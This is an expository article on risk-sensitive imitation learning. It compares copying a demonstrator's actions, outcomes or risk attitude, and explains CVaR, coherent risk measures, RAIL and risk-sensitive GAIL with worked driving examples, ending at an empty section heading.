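# Should an imitation agent match its demonstrator's risk profile or be safer than the demonstrations?

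## Imitation learning, uncertain outcomes and measures of risk

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, car or program, learns a task from recordings of a demonstrator performing it, without a hand-written definition of good performance. The demonstrator is usually called an "expert" in papers, but may be a person, a scripted controller or another trained program, and need not be especially good at the task.

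Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, put ten people in a driving simulator and had them follow an erratic driver as closely as they could without colliding. Some were highly risk-averse, giving up closeness to make a crash less likely. Others were nearly risk-neutral, driving almost as if only the average outcome mattered. Suppose an autonomous car has to learn from one of the bolder drivers. Should it keep the gap she kept and accept the chance of a collision that came with it? Or should it treat her driving as evidence of her goals (stay close, don't crash) and look for a way of driving that crashes less often, even if she would never have driven that way herself?

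Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) drew this contrast explicitly in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. They wrote that several earlier methods assume a risk-averse demonstrator and try to match that person's risk profile. Their own method guards against the agent's uncertainty about what the demonstrator wanted, so it can produce policies "potentially safer than the demonstrations". "Potentially" is a fair hedge, since a method that guards against one kind of mistake may not reduce another.

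### Policies, costs and return distributions

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. Each step of a run has a cost, and the cost of the run is the sum over its steps. (Many papers use rewards instead and call the sum the return.) The total varies between runs of the same policy because the world is partly random, and the policy may be too. The policy's return distribution gives the probability of each total. The policy's risk profile is everything about that distribution except the average, especially how bad the bad runs are.

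Most imitation methods instead work with the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there. The average cost of a run is the frequency of each situation and action multiplied by its cost, summed over all of them. An agent that reproduces the demonstrator's occupancy measure therefore has the same average cost as the demonstrator, whatever the individual costs are, so nobody needs to know them.

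An agent can match a demonstrator's occupancy measure, and therefore the average return, without matching the rest of the return distribution. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, call standard imitation learning inherently risk-neutral for this reason. In a hypothetical two-step task, each step offers one action with a penalty of 0 and one with a penalty of 10. One demonstrator tosses a coin to choose her first action and then repeats it, so her total penalty is either 0 or 20. Another tosses a coin and then switches, so his total is always 10. Both take each action half the time at each step, so their occupancy measures and average penalties are identical, but only the first demonstrator risks a total of 20.

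Both of these demonstrators remember what they did. A memoryless policy (papers say "Markovian") depends only on the current state and time step. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) relies on an earlier result that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one memoryless policy. So if the agent and demonstrator are both memoryless and their occupancy measures match perfectly, the agent has copied the demonstrator's policy, and its risk profile too. Their risk profiles can differ when the demonstrator reacts to how the run has gone so far, as people do, or when the match is only approximate, as it always is in practice.

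### Learning from demonstrations

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to fit a policy to recorded situations and the demonstrator's actions in them. When the agent acts by itself, a small error takes it into situations the demonstrator never encountered, where it has no examples and makes more errors. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, warn that this drift can end in catastrophic failure. An agent trained to copy a careful driver may therefore still be more dangerous than she is. Copying also preserves the demonstrator's faults. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, points out that human demonstrators overshoot turns and hesitate, and that even a perfect copy of such demonstrations can perform poorly.

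Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward or cost that the demonstrator was pursuing from their behaviour, then searches for a policy that performs well under it. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the demonstrator never visited. A robot that infers a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a new route. The weakness of this approach is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all policies equally good. Each algorithm therefore needs another criterion for choosing among reward functions.

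Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) learns a policy without first inferring a cost. Ho and Ermon showed that inferring a cost and then optimising for it amounts to seeking a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the demonstrator's, so they aimed at the occupancy measure directly. A classifier, called the discriminator, learns to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns more reward when the classifier finds its actions more like the demonstrator's. The two train in alternation until the classifier can no longer tell their actions apart. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully count GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning, because it recovers no reward function. GAIL also does not ensure that the agent matches the demonstrator's risk profile. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*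 (Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018), which adds a risk term to GAIL, argues that the agent's worst runs can still differ a lot from the demonstrator's after training has brought the occupancy measures together.

### Value at risk and CVaR

Comparing bad runs requires a number for how bad they are. Suppose a task allows two policies, Safe and Risky. Safe has a cost of 10 on every run. Risky has a cost of 5 with probability 0.9 and 40 with probability 0.1. Risky's average cost is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 8.5, which is lower than Safe's 10, so someone who cares only about the average picks Risky.

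Value at risk (VaR) at 20% is the lowest cost that at least 80% of runs do not exceed. For Risky that is 5, because nine runs in ten cost 5. By this measure Risky looks twice as good as Safe, and it would look just as good if the bad outcome cost 4,000 instead of 40. Brown and colleagues object to VaR because it ignores costs above the threshold. They add that finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general.

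Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the costs beyond the threshold, so CVaR at 20% is the average cost of the worst 20% of runs. For Risky, half of those runs cost 40 and the other half cost 5, so its CVaR at 20% is 22.5.

| | Safe | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 10 | 8.5 |
| VaR at 20% | 10 | 5 |
| CVaR at 20% | 10 | 22.5 |
| CVaR at 5% | 10 | 40 |

Papers often define CVaR as the average cost of the runs that reach or exceed VaR. That works for continuous distributions and fails here. Every run of Risky costs at least 5, so the definition would average over all of them and return 8.5. Lacotte and colleagues use a formula that covers both cases. With C for the cost of a run and α for the tail fraction,

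CVaR = the minimum over ν of { ν + (1/α) × E[max(C − ν, 0)] }

where E stands for the average and ν is a trial threshold. At α = 0.2 the best threshold for Risky is 5. Costs exceed it by 35 in one run out of ten, or 3.5 on average, and 5 + 3.5/0.2 = 22.5. The same expression, 5 + 3.5/α, holds for every α from 0.1 to 1, and it equals Safe's 10 at α = 0.7. Someone who judges by CVaR alone thus prefers Risky only if the "tail" covers more than 70% of all runs.

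CVaR still summarizes a distribution as one number. The Wasserstein distance compares two whole distributions. It is the average amount outcomes must shift to turn one into the other. Turning Safe into Risky lowers nine runs in ten by 5 and raises one in ten by 30, so the distance is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.5, although the averages differ by only 1.5.

### Coherent risk measures

Both the average and CVaR belong to a family that Artzner and colleagues defined in 1999 and that Singh and colleagues brought into inverse reinforcement learning. A risk measure ρ turns an uncertain cost into one number. It is coherent if it obeys four axioms for any uncertain costs Z and Z′:

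- Monotonicity: if Z is no greater than Z′ however things turn out, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
- Translation invariance: adding a certain cost a adds exactly a, so ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every cost by a number k ≥ 0 multiplies the risk by k, so ρ(kZ) = kρ(Z).
- Subadditivity: two costs together are no riskier than the two taken separately, so ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′).

Subadditivity is the idea that spreading one's bets should not increase risk, and VaR violates it. At the 15% level, a single Risky gamble has a VaR of 5. Two independent ones both turn out well only 81% of the time, short of the required 85%, so the pair has a VaR of 45, where the axiom allows at most 10. Positive homogeneity is perhaps the axiom most open to doubt, since it rules out becoming more cautious merely because the stakes have grown.

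The four axioms have a second reading, which a representation theorem makes exact. For a finite set of outcomes i with probabilities p(i), a risk measure is coherent if and only if, for some compact convex set B of weightings,

ρ(Z) = the maximum over ζ in B of Σ p(i) ζ(i) Z(i).

Each weighting ζ is non-negative and makes the products p(i)ζ(i) sum to 1, so the products are themselves probabilities, distorted from the original p(i). A coherent measure is therefore the worst average that any allowed distortion can produce. If no distortion is allowed, this is the ordinary average. If all the probability can be moved to any single outcome, it is the worst case. CVaR allows the probability of any outcome to be multiplied by at most 1/α. At 20% the factor is 5, so the probability of Risky's bad outcome can rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and the average is then 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 5, which is again 22.5.

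Singh and colleagues value this reading because it also covers people who do not know the odds. They cite Ellsberg's example of two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People prefer to draw from the known urn whether the prize is for red or for black. No single guess about the mixture can justify both choices, but a worst-case average can. Someone who thinks the share of red could be anywhere between 40% and 60%, and who judges by the worst case, gives the unknown urn a 40% chance of producing the winning colour in either bet, compared with 50% for the known urn.

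Papers in this literature use different conventions for CVaR. Singh and colleagues and Lacotte and colleagues write α = 0.05 for the worst 5% of runs, so α = 1 gives the ordinary average. Brown and colleagues write α = 0.95 for the same 5% tail. They also measure rewards rather than costs, so they maximise CVaR where the others would minimise it. A reader who mixes up the conventions can get the opposite answer. The worst 5% of Risky's runs have an average cost of 40, far more than Safe's, while the worst 95% have an average cost of about 8.7, which is less than Safe's.

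The meaning of λ also varies between papers. Lacotte and colleagues add λ times CVaR to the average cost, while Brown and colleagues multiply the average by λ and CVaR by 1 − λ. With λ at 0.9 and CVaR at 20%, the first formula scores Safe at 19 and Risky at 28.75, and the second scores them at 10 and 9.9, so Safe has the lower cost under the first and Risky under the second. It is less ambiguous to give the tail weight, which is the multiplier on CVaR when the average has a weight of 1. Brown and colleagues' λ of 0.9 corresponds to a tail weight of about 0.11, and Safe and Risky tie at 0.12.

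### Attitudes, profiles and two sources of risk

A tail weight is one way of stating a decision-maker's risk attitude, which is how they trade average results against the chance of bad ones. A risk profile belongs to a policy in an environment, so the same attitude can produce different profiles when the environment changes. For example, a driver who judges by CVaR at 20% picks Safe over Risky, and her runs all cost 10. If Risky's bad outcome cost 12 instead of 40, its CVaR at 20% would fall to 8.5 and she would pick Risky. Her profile would change although her attitude had not. A risk-neutral driver would also pick Risky here, so two people with different attitudes would leave identical recordings. The literature does not use the two terms consistently. Lazzati and Metelli use "risk attitude" for the shape of the return distribution, which is a profile in the sense used here, whereas Singh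 and colleagues model the person's own risk measure.

Risk also has two sources, and the contrast that Brown and colleagues drew applies to both. The first is chance in the world, or aleatoric risk. The car ahead brakes hard on some runs and not on others, and knowing more about what the follower wants would not change that. The second is uncertainty about aims, a form of epistemic risk. Brown and colleagues describe a vacuuming robot that meets a floor pattern it has never seen. The robot may be able to predict exactly what will happen if it drives on, but the demonstrations don't show whether its owner would mind. Repetition does not average this risk out, because if she does mind, every run is a bad one.

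The arithmetic is the same for both. If Risky's probabilities are shares of runs, 22.5 is the average cost of the worst fifth of runs. If they are degrees of belief about what the owner wants, with a 90% chance that driving on costs her 5 and a 10% chance that it costs her 40, 22.5 is the average cost under the least favourable fifth of the robot's beliefs. The agent has something to match only under the first reading, because the owner presumably knows whether she minds, so her behaviour has no spread of the second kind to copy. Brown and colleagues see no obvious way to carry the matching methods over to their setting. The two aims are sometimes compatible, since a car could keep the demonstrator's gap behind an erratic leader and still slow down for an object in the road that none of her recordings contain.

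## Copying actions, outcomes or attitudes to risk

An agent can match its demonstrator by acting as she does, getting the results she gets, or weighing risks as she does. These aims can require quite different policies, and only some of those policies preserve her risk profile.

- Copying actions: in every situation, the agent takes each action with the same probability as the demonstrator.
- Matching outcomes: the agent's return distribution equals the demonstrator's or, where that is impossible, comes as close as it can, for example in Wasserstein distance. The actions behind it may differ from hers.
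- Matching the attitude: the agent takes over ρ, the demonstrator's way of scoring an uncertain cost C, and chooses the policy with the lowest ρ(C) when the agent itself carries it out.

Copying the demonstrator's actions also reproduces her outcomes and her attitude to risk, ρ, if the agent has her abilities, memory and senses and works in the same environment, and if she always did what was best according to ρ. In practice the agent usually differs from her in some way.

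Even "the same actions in the same situations" can be ambiguous. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that a human demonstrator may have more sensory input than the robot that learns from her. Suppose she brakes when she sees brake lights two cars ahead, but the robot can see only the nearest car. In her recordings, she will sometimes brake and sometimes not in situations that look identical to the robot. A robot that brakes at random with the same frequency has copied her as well as its senses allow, but it will often brake at the wrong moment.

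Demonstrators also make slips, which Sriraman and colleagues model by letting a random action replace the intended one with probability η at each step. Cloning the recordings reproduces these slips. With η at 1% and runs of 100 steps, 63% of runs contain at least one. To perform as well as the demonstrator would without slipping, an agent that has only the recordings needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with their length if she slips about once per run or more. This holds even if the agent is told how often and in what way she slips. If it can instead ask her what she would do in situations it has reached by itself, the number grows only polynomially, although her answers contain slips too. Crashes caused by slips are part of her recorded risk profile, even though she never chose to accept that risk.

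### Same average, different risk

This example uses the earlier two-step task, with penalties of 0 and 1 instead of 0 and 10. Policy X tosses a fair coin once and uses the result for both steps, as the first demonstrator did. Policy Y tosses a fair coin at each step. The two policies have the same occupancy measure and the same average total penalty of 1.

| Total cost | 0 | 1 | 2 | CVaR at 50% |
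|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Policy Y | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1.5 |

The worst half of X's runs all cost 2, while the worst half of Y's are split equally between costs of 2 and 1. Turning X's distribution into Y's means moving a quarter of the runs from 0 to 1 and another quarter from 2 to 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5.

Suppose X is the demonstrator. A memoryless agent that matches X's occupancy measure perfectly must be Y, the only memoryless policy with that measure. Plain cloning also produces Y if the agent's only input is the current step, since half of the recorded actions at each step are the costly one. Here the error happens to make the agent safer than its demonstrator. If the demonstrator is instead the one who switches after his first choice, so that his total cost is always 1, the agent is again Y but is now riskier than he is. So occupancy matching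 doesn't reliably raise or lower risk. It loses the connection between what happened earlier in a run and what the demonstrator did next.

Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which the randomness comes from the environment. The demonstrator receives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and either way she reaches the same final situation, where she can take a further reward of 1 or decline it. She takes it only if her first reward was 0, so she always finishes with a total of 1. A memoryless agent can't tell the two histories apart. Whatever its probability of taking the second reward, half of its runs end with 0 or 2 instead of 1, and its distribution of total reward is at a distance of 0.5 from hers. To match her, the agent has to remember the reward it has collected, and Lazzati and Metelli's algorithms for matching outcomes give it this memory.

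Comparing CVaR at one level as well does not always help. At 5%, X and Y have the same CVaR, because each has a total of 2 in at least a quarter of its runs. For this reason, Lazzati and Metelli object to earlier methods that match only the average and a single CVaR, which they regard as a small part of the distribution.

Small differences in behavior are another source of error, besides memory. Lacotte and colleagues prove that when the occupancy measures of agent and demonstrator differ by a small amount, the gap between their CVaRs at level α can be 1/α times larger, which is 20 times at the 5% level. For example, if the demonstrator's runs all have a cost of 0, and the agent's do too except for 1% with a cost of 100, their average costs differ by 1 but their CVaRs at 5% differ by 20. Under a training objective that measures only the average discrepancy, this agent would appear nearly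 fully trained.

Exact cloning of a memoryless demonstrator does carry the risk profile over, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show how closely cloning can approach that ideal. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which picks the policy under which the recorded actions were most probable. They prove that this estimates the demonstrator's whole distribution over runs, even if she randomises, provided that her policy is among those the agent can represent. For a finite set of N candidate policies and n recorded runs, with probability at least 1 − δ,

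D² ≤ 2 log(N/δ) / n

where D² is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ, here applied to entire runs. If the distributions over runs are close, so is the probability of any event, such as a crash, and nobody needs to know the costs.

The guarantee is weaker for rare disasters than it looks, though. With 1,000 candidate policies, a δ of 5% and 1,000 recorded runs, the bound still allows the copy to crash in 7.8% of runs when the demonstrator crashes in 2%. With 10,000 recorded runs, it allows 3.4%. The real error may be much smaller than in these worst cases, but the copy can appear to match the demonstrator's average outcome with far fewer runs than it needs to match the rate of rare disasters.

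Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same difference between demonstrators with and without memory. They generated 50 small random tasks of five steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and measured the Wasserstein distance between the demonstrator's and agent's return distributions. When the demonstrators were memoryless, plain cloning did better than the three other methods, and its distance fell from 0.085 with 20 recorded runs to 0.003 with 10,000. When the demonstrators had memory, cloning's distance was 0.069 with 1,000 runs and still 0.068 with 10,000. An agent with a full memory of each run could avoid this problem, but it may need exponentially many recordings to copy an arbitrary demonstrator's distribution over runs.

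### An agent less skilled than its demonstrator

So far the agent could do everything the demonstrator could except remember. In this example, it is a less skilled driver than she is. The time taken costs 5 on a fast trip and 8 on a slow one, and a crash adds 100. The demonstrator crashes on 2% of fast trips and 0.2% of slow ones, so her expected costs are 5 + 2 = 7.0 and 8 + 0.2 = 8.2. She is risk-neutral, so she always drives fast. The agent crashes on 5% of fast trips and 0.5% of slow ones, so its expected costs are 10.0 and 8.5.

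| | Fast trips | Crashes | Average cost | CVaR at 5% | Distance from her outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | all | 2% | 7.0 | 45 | 0 |
| Agent copying actions | all | 5% | 10.0 | 105 | 3.0 |
| Agent matching outcomes | one third | 2% | 9.0 | 47 | 2.0 |
| Agent matching attitude | none | 0.5% | 8.5 | 18 | 4.4 |

Copying the demonstrator's actions gives the worst average cost and the worst CVaR. She drove fast because she could do it fairly safely, and the agent can't.

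No mixture of fast and slow trips reproduces her outcomes exactly either. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of methods that learn from a demonstrator's states without a record of her actions, raises a related problem: matching her transitions from state to state assumes that the agent can produce those transitions. The smallest Wasserstein distance this agent can reach is 2.0, by driving fast on a third of its trips, which gives it a crash rate of exactly 2%. With fewer fast trips, it would crash less often than she does and the distance would grow. The only benefit of this mixture is a closer match to her outcomes, while the agent's average cost per trip is 9.0 when it could be 8.5, and it crashes four times as often as it would by always driving slowly.

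An agent that matches her attitude to risk does what a risk-neutral driver with its abilities would do, which is to drive slowly every time. Its crash rate is then 0.5%, a quarter of hers. So an agent can be safer than the demonstrations without being more cautious than the demonstrator. However, its average cost is higher than hers, and its outcomes are further from hers than those of the agent that simply copies her. Whether it matches the demonstrator depends on whether matching means copying her actions, her outcomes or her attitude to risk.

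To do this, the agent needs to know its own crash rates, which her recordings don't contain. It also needs to know her attitude to risk, though a rough idea is enough in this example. Slow driving gives the agent both a lower average and a lower CVaR, so any tail weight from zero upwards leads to the same choice. The cost of a crash is a bigger problem. Suppose the agent knows that she is risk-neutral but not that a crash costs her 100. Her choice to drive fast implies only that a crash costs less than about 167, since above that she would have driven slowly. The agent should drive slowly if a crash costs more than about 67 and fast if it costs less. Her recordings would be the same for any cost between zero and about 167, so the agent can't work out from them which to do.

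### An agent more skilled than its demonstrator

If the demonstrator and the agent swap abilities, the demonstrator crashes on 5% of fast trips and 0.5% of slow ones, and the agent crashes on 2% and 0.2%. Because the demonstrator is risk-neutral, she drives slowly, at an average cost of 8.5.

If the more skilled agent copies the driver's actions, it drives slowly and crashes on 0.2% of trips, which is safer than she is. If it matches her attitude to risk, it drives fast, because the expected cost is 7.0 driving fast and 8.2 driving slowly. It then crashes on 2% of trips, four times her rate, and its CVaR at 5% is 45, compared with her 18. This reverses the result for the clumsier agent. A risk-neutral driver who becomes more skilled has reason to drive faster, and an agent with her attitude does the same. She might well approve, since by her own standard 7.0 is a better result than 8.5, but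 matching her attitude does not guarantee a crash rate at or below hers.

Matching outcomes can also go wrong, because it penalises the agent for being safer than the demonstrator. The closest the agent can come to the demonstrator's distribution of outcomes is to drive slowly on every trip, which leaves a Wasserstein distance of 0.3. All of that distance comes from crashing too seldom: 0.3% of trips end well that would have ended in a crash for her, and each of those outcomes is better by 100. Suppose the agent could also drive just as slowly but carelessly, with a crash rate of 0.5%. The distance would then be zero, so an agent that minimised it would choose to be careless. Nobody would want this from a car, and machines may well be more able than their demonstrators. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, list faster reactions, more precise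 control and lossless memory among the advantages that machines can have over the people they learn from.

### "Equal to" and "no worse than"

The problem with the careless driver arises from requiring the agent to equal the demonstrator. Two-sided matching penalises any difference from the demonstrator, while one-sided matching penalises the agent only for doing worse. Papers switch between the two with little comment. Lazzati and Metelli write the basic aim of imitation learning as minimising the absolute difference between the average returns of agent and demonstrator, which treats doing better as an error. Foster and colleagues subtract the agent's average return from the demonstrator's, so the result is negative when the agent does better.

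Lacotte and colleagues start from a one-sided aim for risk:

minimise the average of C, subject to CVaR(C) ≤ the demonstrator's CVaR.

With CVaR at 5%, this makes the clumsy agent always drive slowly, which gives it the lowest average cost it can achieve and a CVaR of 18, well below her 45. For the skilled agent the limit is 18. Always driving slowly would give it a CVaR of only 12, so it drives fast on about 17% of trips, which lowers its average cost to about 8.0 and raises its CVaR to 18. It never has to crash just to resemble her. However, the constraint permits as much risk as her bad runs imply, and an agent that otherwise minimises average cost will take all of that risk whenever driving fast lowers the average.

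These calculations assume that the agent knows the costs. Usually it doesn't, and one-sided matching is then hard to maintain. The standard remedy is to ask for a policy that does at least as well as the demonstrator under every cost function in some set. If the set contains every possible cost function, it also contains the negative of each one. A policy that does better than the demonstrator under one function does worse under its negative, so it can only do at least as well under both by doing equally well. This may be why Lacotte and colleagues begin with "at least as well as" but describe the algorithms they derive as matching the risk profiles of agent and demonstrator.

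Ho and Ermon show that two older families of methods differ in the set of cost functions they allow. In both, the cost is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes taken and number of crashes, and the agent is judged by the allowed cost function on which it compares worst with the demonstrator. If the weights may be positive or negative, this worst case is the distance between the agent's average features and the demonstrator's, so crashing less is penalized as well as crashing more. If the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, the worst case is the largest excess of the agent over the demonstrator on any single feature. The skilled agent that drives slowly takes as long as its demonstrator and crashes less, so its largest excess is zero and it has nothing to correct. Ruling out negative weights adds the information that crashes are bad, which the demonstrations alone don't supply.

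Shah and colleagues go beyond "no worse than". They start from the idea that people often settle for behaviour they find acceptable instead of looking for the best, so an agent should aim to be acceptable too. For a feature with value f in the agent's run and f′ in a demonstration, the penalty, which they call subdominance, is

max(a(f − f′) + 1, 0)

where a is a positive number that sets the margin. In their example of a simulated lunar lander, one feature is the distance from the landing pad. Let a be 2 and let the demonstrator land 3 units away. An agent that also lands 3 units away has a penalty of 1, at 4 units the penalty is 3, and at 2.5 units or closer it is zero. If the penalty is zero on every feature, the agent's run costs no more than the demonstration under any non-negative weights, so nobody has to know what the weights are.

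Shah and colleagues object that matching a demonstrator's average cost guarantees an acceptable result only on average. Under subdominance, by contrast, an unusually good landing doesn't lower the penalty further once it is past the margin, so it can't make up for a bad one. But the penalty grows only in proportion to how bad a run is, so a rare disaster gets no more weight than its size and frequency give it.

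An agent that is worse at the task than its demonstrator may be unable to satisfy any such condition on every feature. The clumsy driver can match either its demonstrator's speed, with a 5% crash rate, or her 2% crash rate, with an average time cost of 7 instead of 5. Knowing that time and crashes are both bad doesn't help it choose, because it must also decide how much time a crash is worth, which requires the costs and attitude to risk it was trying to do without.

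## Matching the demonstrator's distribution of outcomes

An agent can match its demonstrator's average performance and still do far worse in its worst runs. Between 2017 and 2019, two groups tried to fix this by adding CVaR to generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains an agent until a classifier can no longer distinguish its actions from the demonstrator's. A 2025 method compares the full return distributions of agent and demonstrator, but its practical algorithms require known rewards, and it has so far been tested only on very small tasks.

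### RAIL: a penalty on the agent's worst runs

Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, ran GAIL agents and their demonstrators 250 times each on two simulated robot tasks: Hopper, where a one-legged robot hops forward, and Humanoid, where a robot with a human shape has to walk. The GAIL agents had more runs with very high costs, far out in the tail of the distribution. Their response was risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL), which adds a CVaR term to GAIL's objective:

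E[log D] + E_dem[log(1 − D)] − H + λ × CVaR(R)

D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that an action came from the agent rather than the demonstrator. E averages over the agent's actions and E_dem over the demonstrator's. H is a bonus for randomness in the agent's choices. R is the cost the classifier assigns to a run, which increases with D at each step. Training adjusts the classifier to maximize the whole expression and the agent to minimize it. Santara and colleagues used CVaR at 10% and a tail weight λ between 0.25 and 0.75, depending on the task.

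Training does not use the true costs. In the CVaR term, a bad run is one that looks unlike the demonstrator's, which is not necessarily one in which the robot falls over. Santara and colleagues tested whether these two kinds of bad run coincide by scoring 50 runs of each trained agent with the true costs on five simulated tasks. The demonstrators were programs trained on those same costs. Most of the costs are negative because they are rewards with the sign reversed, so lower is still better.

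| CVaR at 10% | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6.3 | 13.3 | 9.4 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Hopper | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| Walker | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

RAIL had a better CVaR than GAIL on all five tasks. GAIL's CVaR was worse than the demonstrator's on four of them but 45% better on Walker, even though GAIL has no risk term. RAIL matched the demonstrator's risk only on Humanoid. Its CVaR was 39% better than the demonstrator's on Hopper, 71% better on Walker, and 48% worse on Reacher.

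These figures rest on only five runs per agent and task, the worst 10% of 50, and have no error bars. On Hopper, the demonstrator and the RAIL agent have almost the same value at risk (−3,755 and −3,746), so the whole difference between their CVaRs comes from the few runs beyond that point. As few as two early falls by the demonstrator could account for it. Santara, Naik and colleagues (2018) called RAIL the superior choice for learning low-risk policies in complex environments in a two-page conference version of the paper, but so few runs are weak evidence for that claim.

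Lacotte and colleagues raised a more basic objection, which is that RAIL's objective compares the agent's worst runs with the demonstrator's average. RAIL would therefore penalise even a perfect copy of the demonstrator, because her worst runs differ from her average. This is a fault only if the aim is to match her. Santara and colleagues had said they wanted to reduce tail risk "irrespective of the expert's risk preferences", and an engineer who wants fewer falls may not mind the objective's bias towards caution.

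The two groups also disagree about whether GAIL has heavy tails. Lacotte and colleagues used the same published GAIL code and did not see such poor tails. They were not surprised, because the same action in the same situation always has the same result in these simulations, so runs differ only because of the policy's own randomness. But that randomness can be enough to produce a heavy tail. In Santara and colleagues' Humanoid experiment, at least 90% of the demonstrator's runs had a cost of −9,840 or less, but the worst 10% averaged −4,591, so even a well-trained policy sometimes failed badly in a deterministic simulation. The two groups may have trained GAIL agents of different quality. Lacotte and colleagues' tables cover only versions of the tasks with added noise, so they don't show whether GAIL has heavy tails on the originals.

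Lacotte and colleagues also found what looked like a mistake in the formula for RAIL's training step, which gave a single number instead of one for each policy parameter. They corrected it for their comparison, so the version of RAIL they tested differs slightly from the 2017 version.

### From a limit on CVaR to risk-sensitive GAIL

Lacotte and colleagues' own method, risk-sensitive GAIL, starts from a one-sided aim: minimise the agent's average cost, subject to a CVaR no higher than the demonstrator's. With C for the cost of the agent's run and C_dem for the cost of the demonstrator's, they move the limit into the objective:

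minimise over policies, maximise over λ ≥ 0: E[C] − E[C_dem] + λ × (CVaR(C) − CVaR(C_dem))

If the agent's CVaR is higher than the demonstrator's, a large λ makes this expression arbitrarily large. Otherwise, the expression is largest at λ = 0. The best policy must therefore have a CVaR no higher than the demonstrator's. Subtracting E[C_dem] makes no difference at this stage because it is the same for every policy.

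The agent can't compute any of this, because it has no access to the costs. Lacotte and colleagues replace the true cost with the worst case over every function f that assigns a cost to each situation and action. An exact copy of the demonstrator scores 0 under every f. No policy can have a worst-case score below 0, because f can be zero everywhere.

Next they reverse the order of the steps, fixing λ first and then looking for the best policy at that λ. The limit on CVaR then becomes a penalty, with λ as the weight on the tail, so a slightly higher CVaR is acceptable if the average falls enough to offset it. In practice they try a few values of λ. Finally, they add GAIL's bonus for randomness and a term that restricts f. Without that restriction, when there are few demonstrations, some strange cost function would always separate the agent from the demonstrator.

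The unknown cost also changes what the agent has to match. CVaR at level α is the highest average cost that anyone can produce by multiplying the probability of each run by at most 1/α. If the costs were known, only one such reweighting would matter, the one that moves as much probability as possible to the most expensive runs. Without the costs, the agent doesn't know which of its runs are the bad ones, so any reweighting might turn out to be the relevant one. Each reweighting implies its own frequencies of situations and actions, called a distorted occupancy measure, and each policy has a whole set of them. Lacotte and colleagues prove that the worst case over cost functions equals, up to a constant factor,

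the maximum over d in the agent's set of the minimum over d′ in the demonstrator's set of the distance between d and d′.

The method pairs each distorted occupancy measure of the agent with the demonstrator's nearest distorted occupancy measure, and the score is the largest distance between any of these pairs. One restriction on f makes this distance the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL also uses, and another makes it the Wasserstein distance. If the tail weight is zero, the agent and the demonstrator each have only their ordinary occupancy measure, and the method reduces to GAIL.

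In the two-step task with penalties of 0 and 1, policy X tosses a coin once and uses the result for both steps, policy Y tosses a coin at each step, and the switching policy tosses a coin and then does the opposite at the second step. If the situation is the same at both steps, the occupancy measure is just the share of actions that are penalized, which is 50% for all three policies. CVaR at 50% can at most double the probability of each run. For X, all the probability can move to the runs with two penalized actions or to the runs with none, so the distorted share can be anything from 0% to 100%. For Y, each of these two kinds of run can receive at most half of the probability, which limits the share to between 25% and 75%. Every run of the switching policy has one penalized action, so its share stays at 50%.

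| Agent | Ordinary share | Distorted range | Risk-sensitive GAIL's gap if the demonstrator is X | The same if the demonstrator switches | RAIL's gap with either demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 0–100% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Y | 50% | 25–75% | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Switching | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gaps are in percentage points and, for simplicity, cover only CVaR, not the average cost. GAIL's gap would be zero in every row. RAIL measures the distance to the demonstrator's ordinary 50%, so it would penalise an exact copy of X and favour the switching policy whoever the demonstrator is. Risk-sensitive GAIL penalises an agent only if its runs vary more than the demonstrator's.

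The original "at least as well as" therefore still partly holds, even though Lacotte and colleagues describe the result as matching. Taking the worst case over all cost functions and their negatives forces average costs to be equal, but not risks. An agent with less varied runs than X has a lower CVaR than X whether the costly action is counted as a cost or a benefit. But the method does not favor this safer agent over an exact copy, because both score zero.

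Risk-sensitive GAIL searches only among memoryless policies, and of the three policies in the table only Y is memoryless. If the demonstrator switches, the method cannot produce an agent with a gap of zero.

### How much risk a small gap can hide

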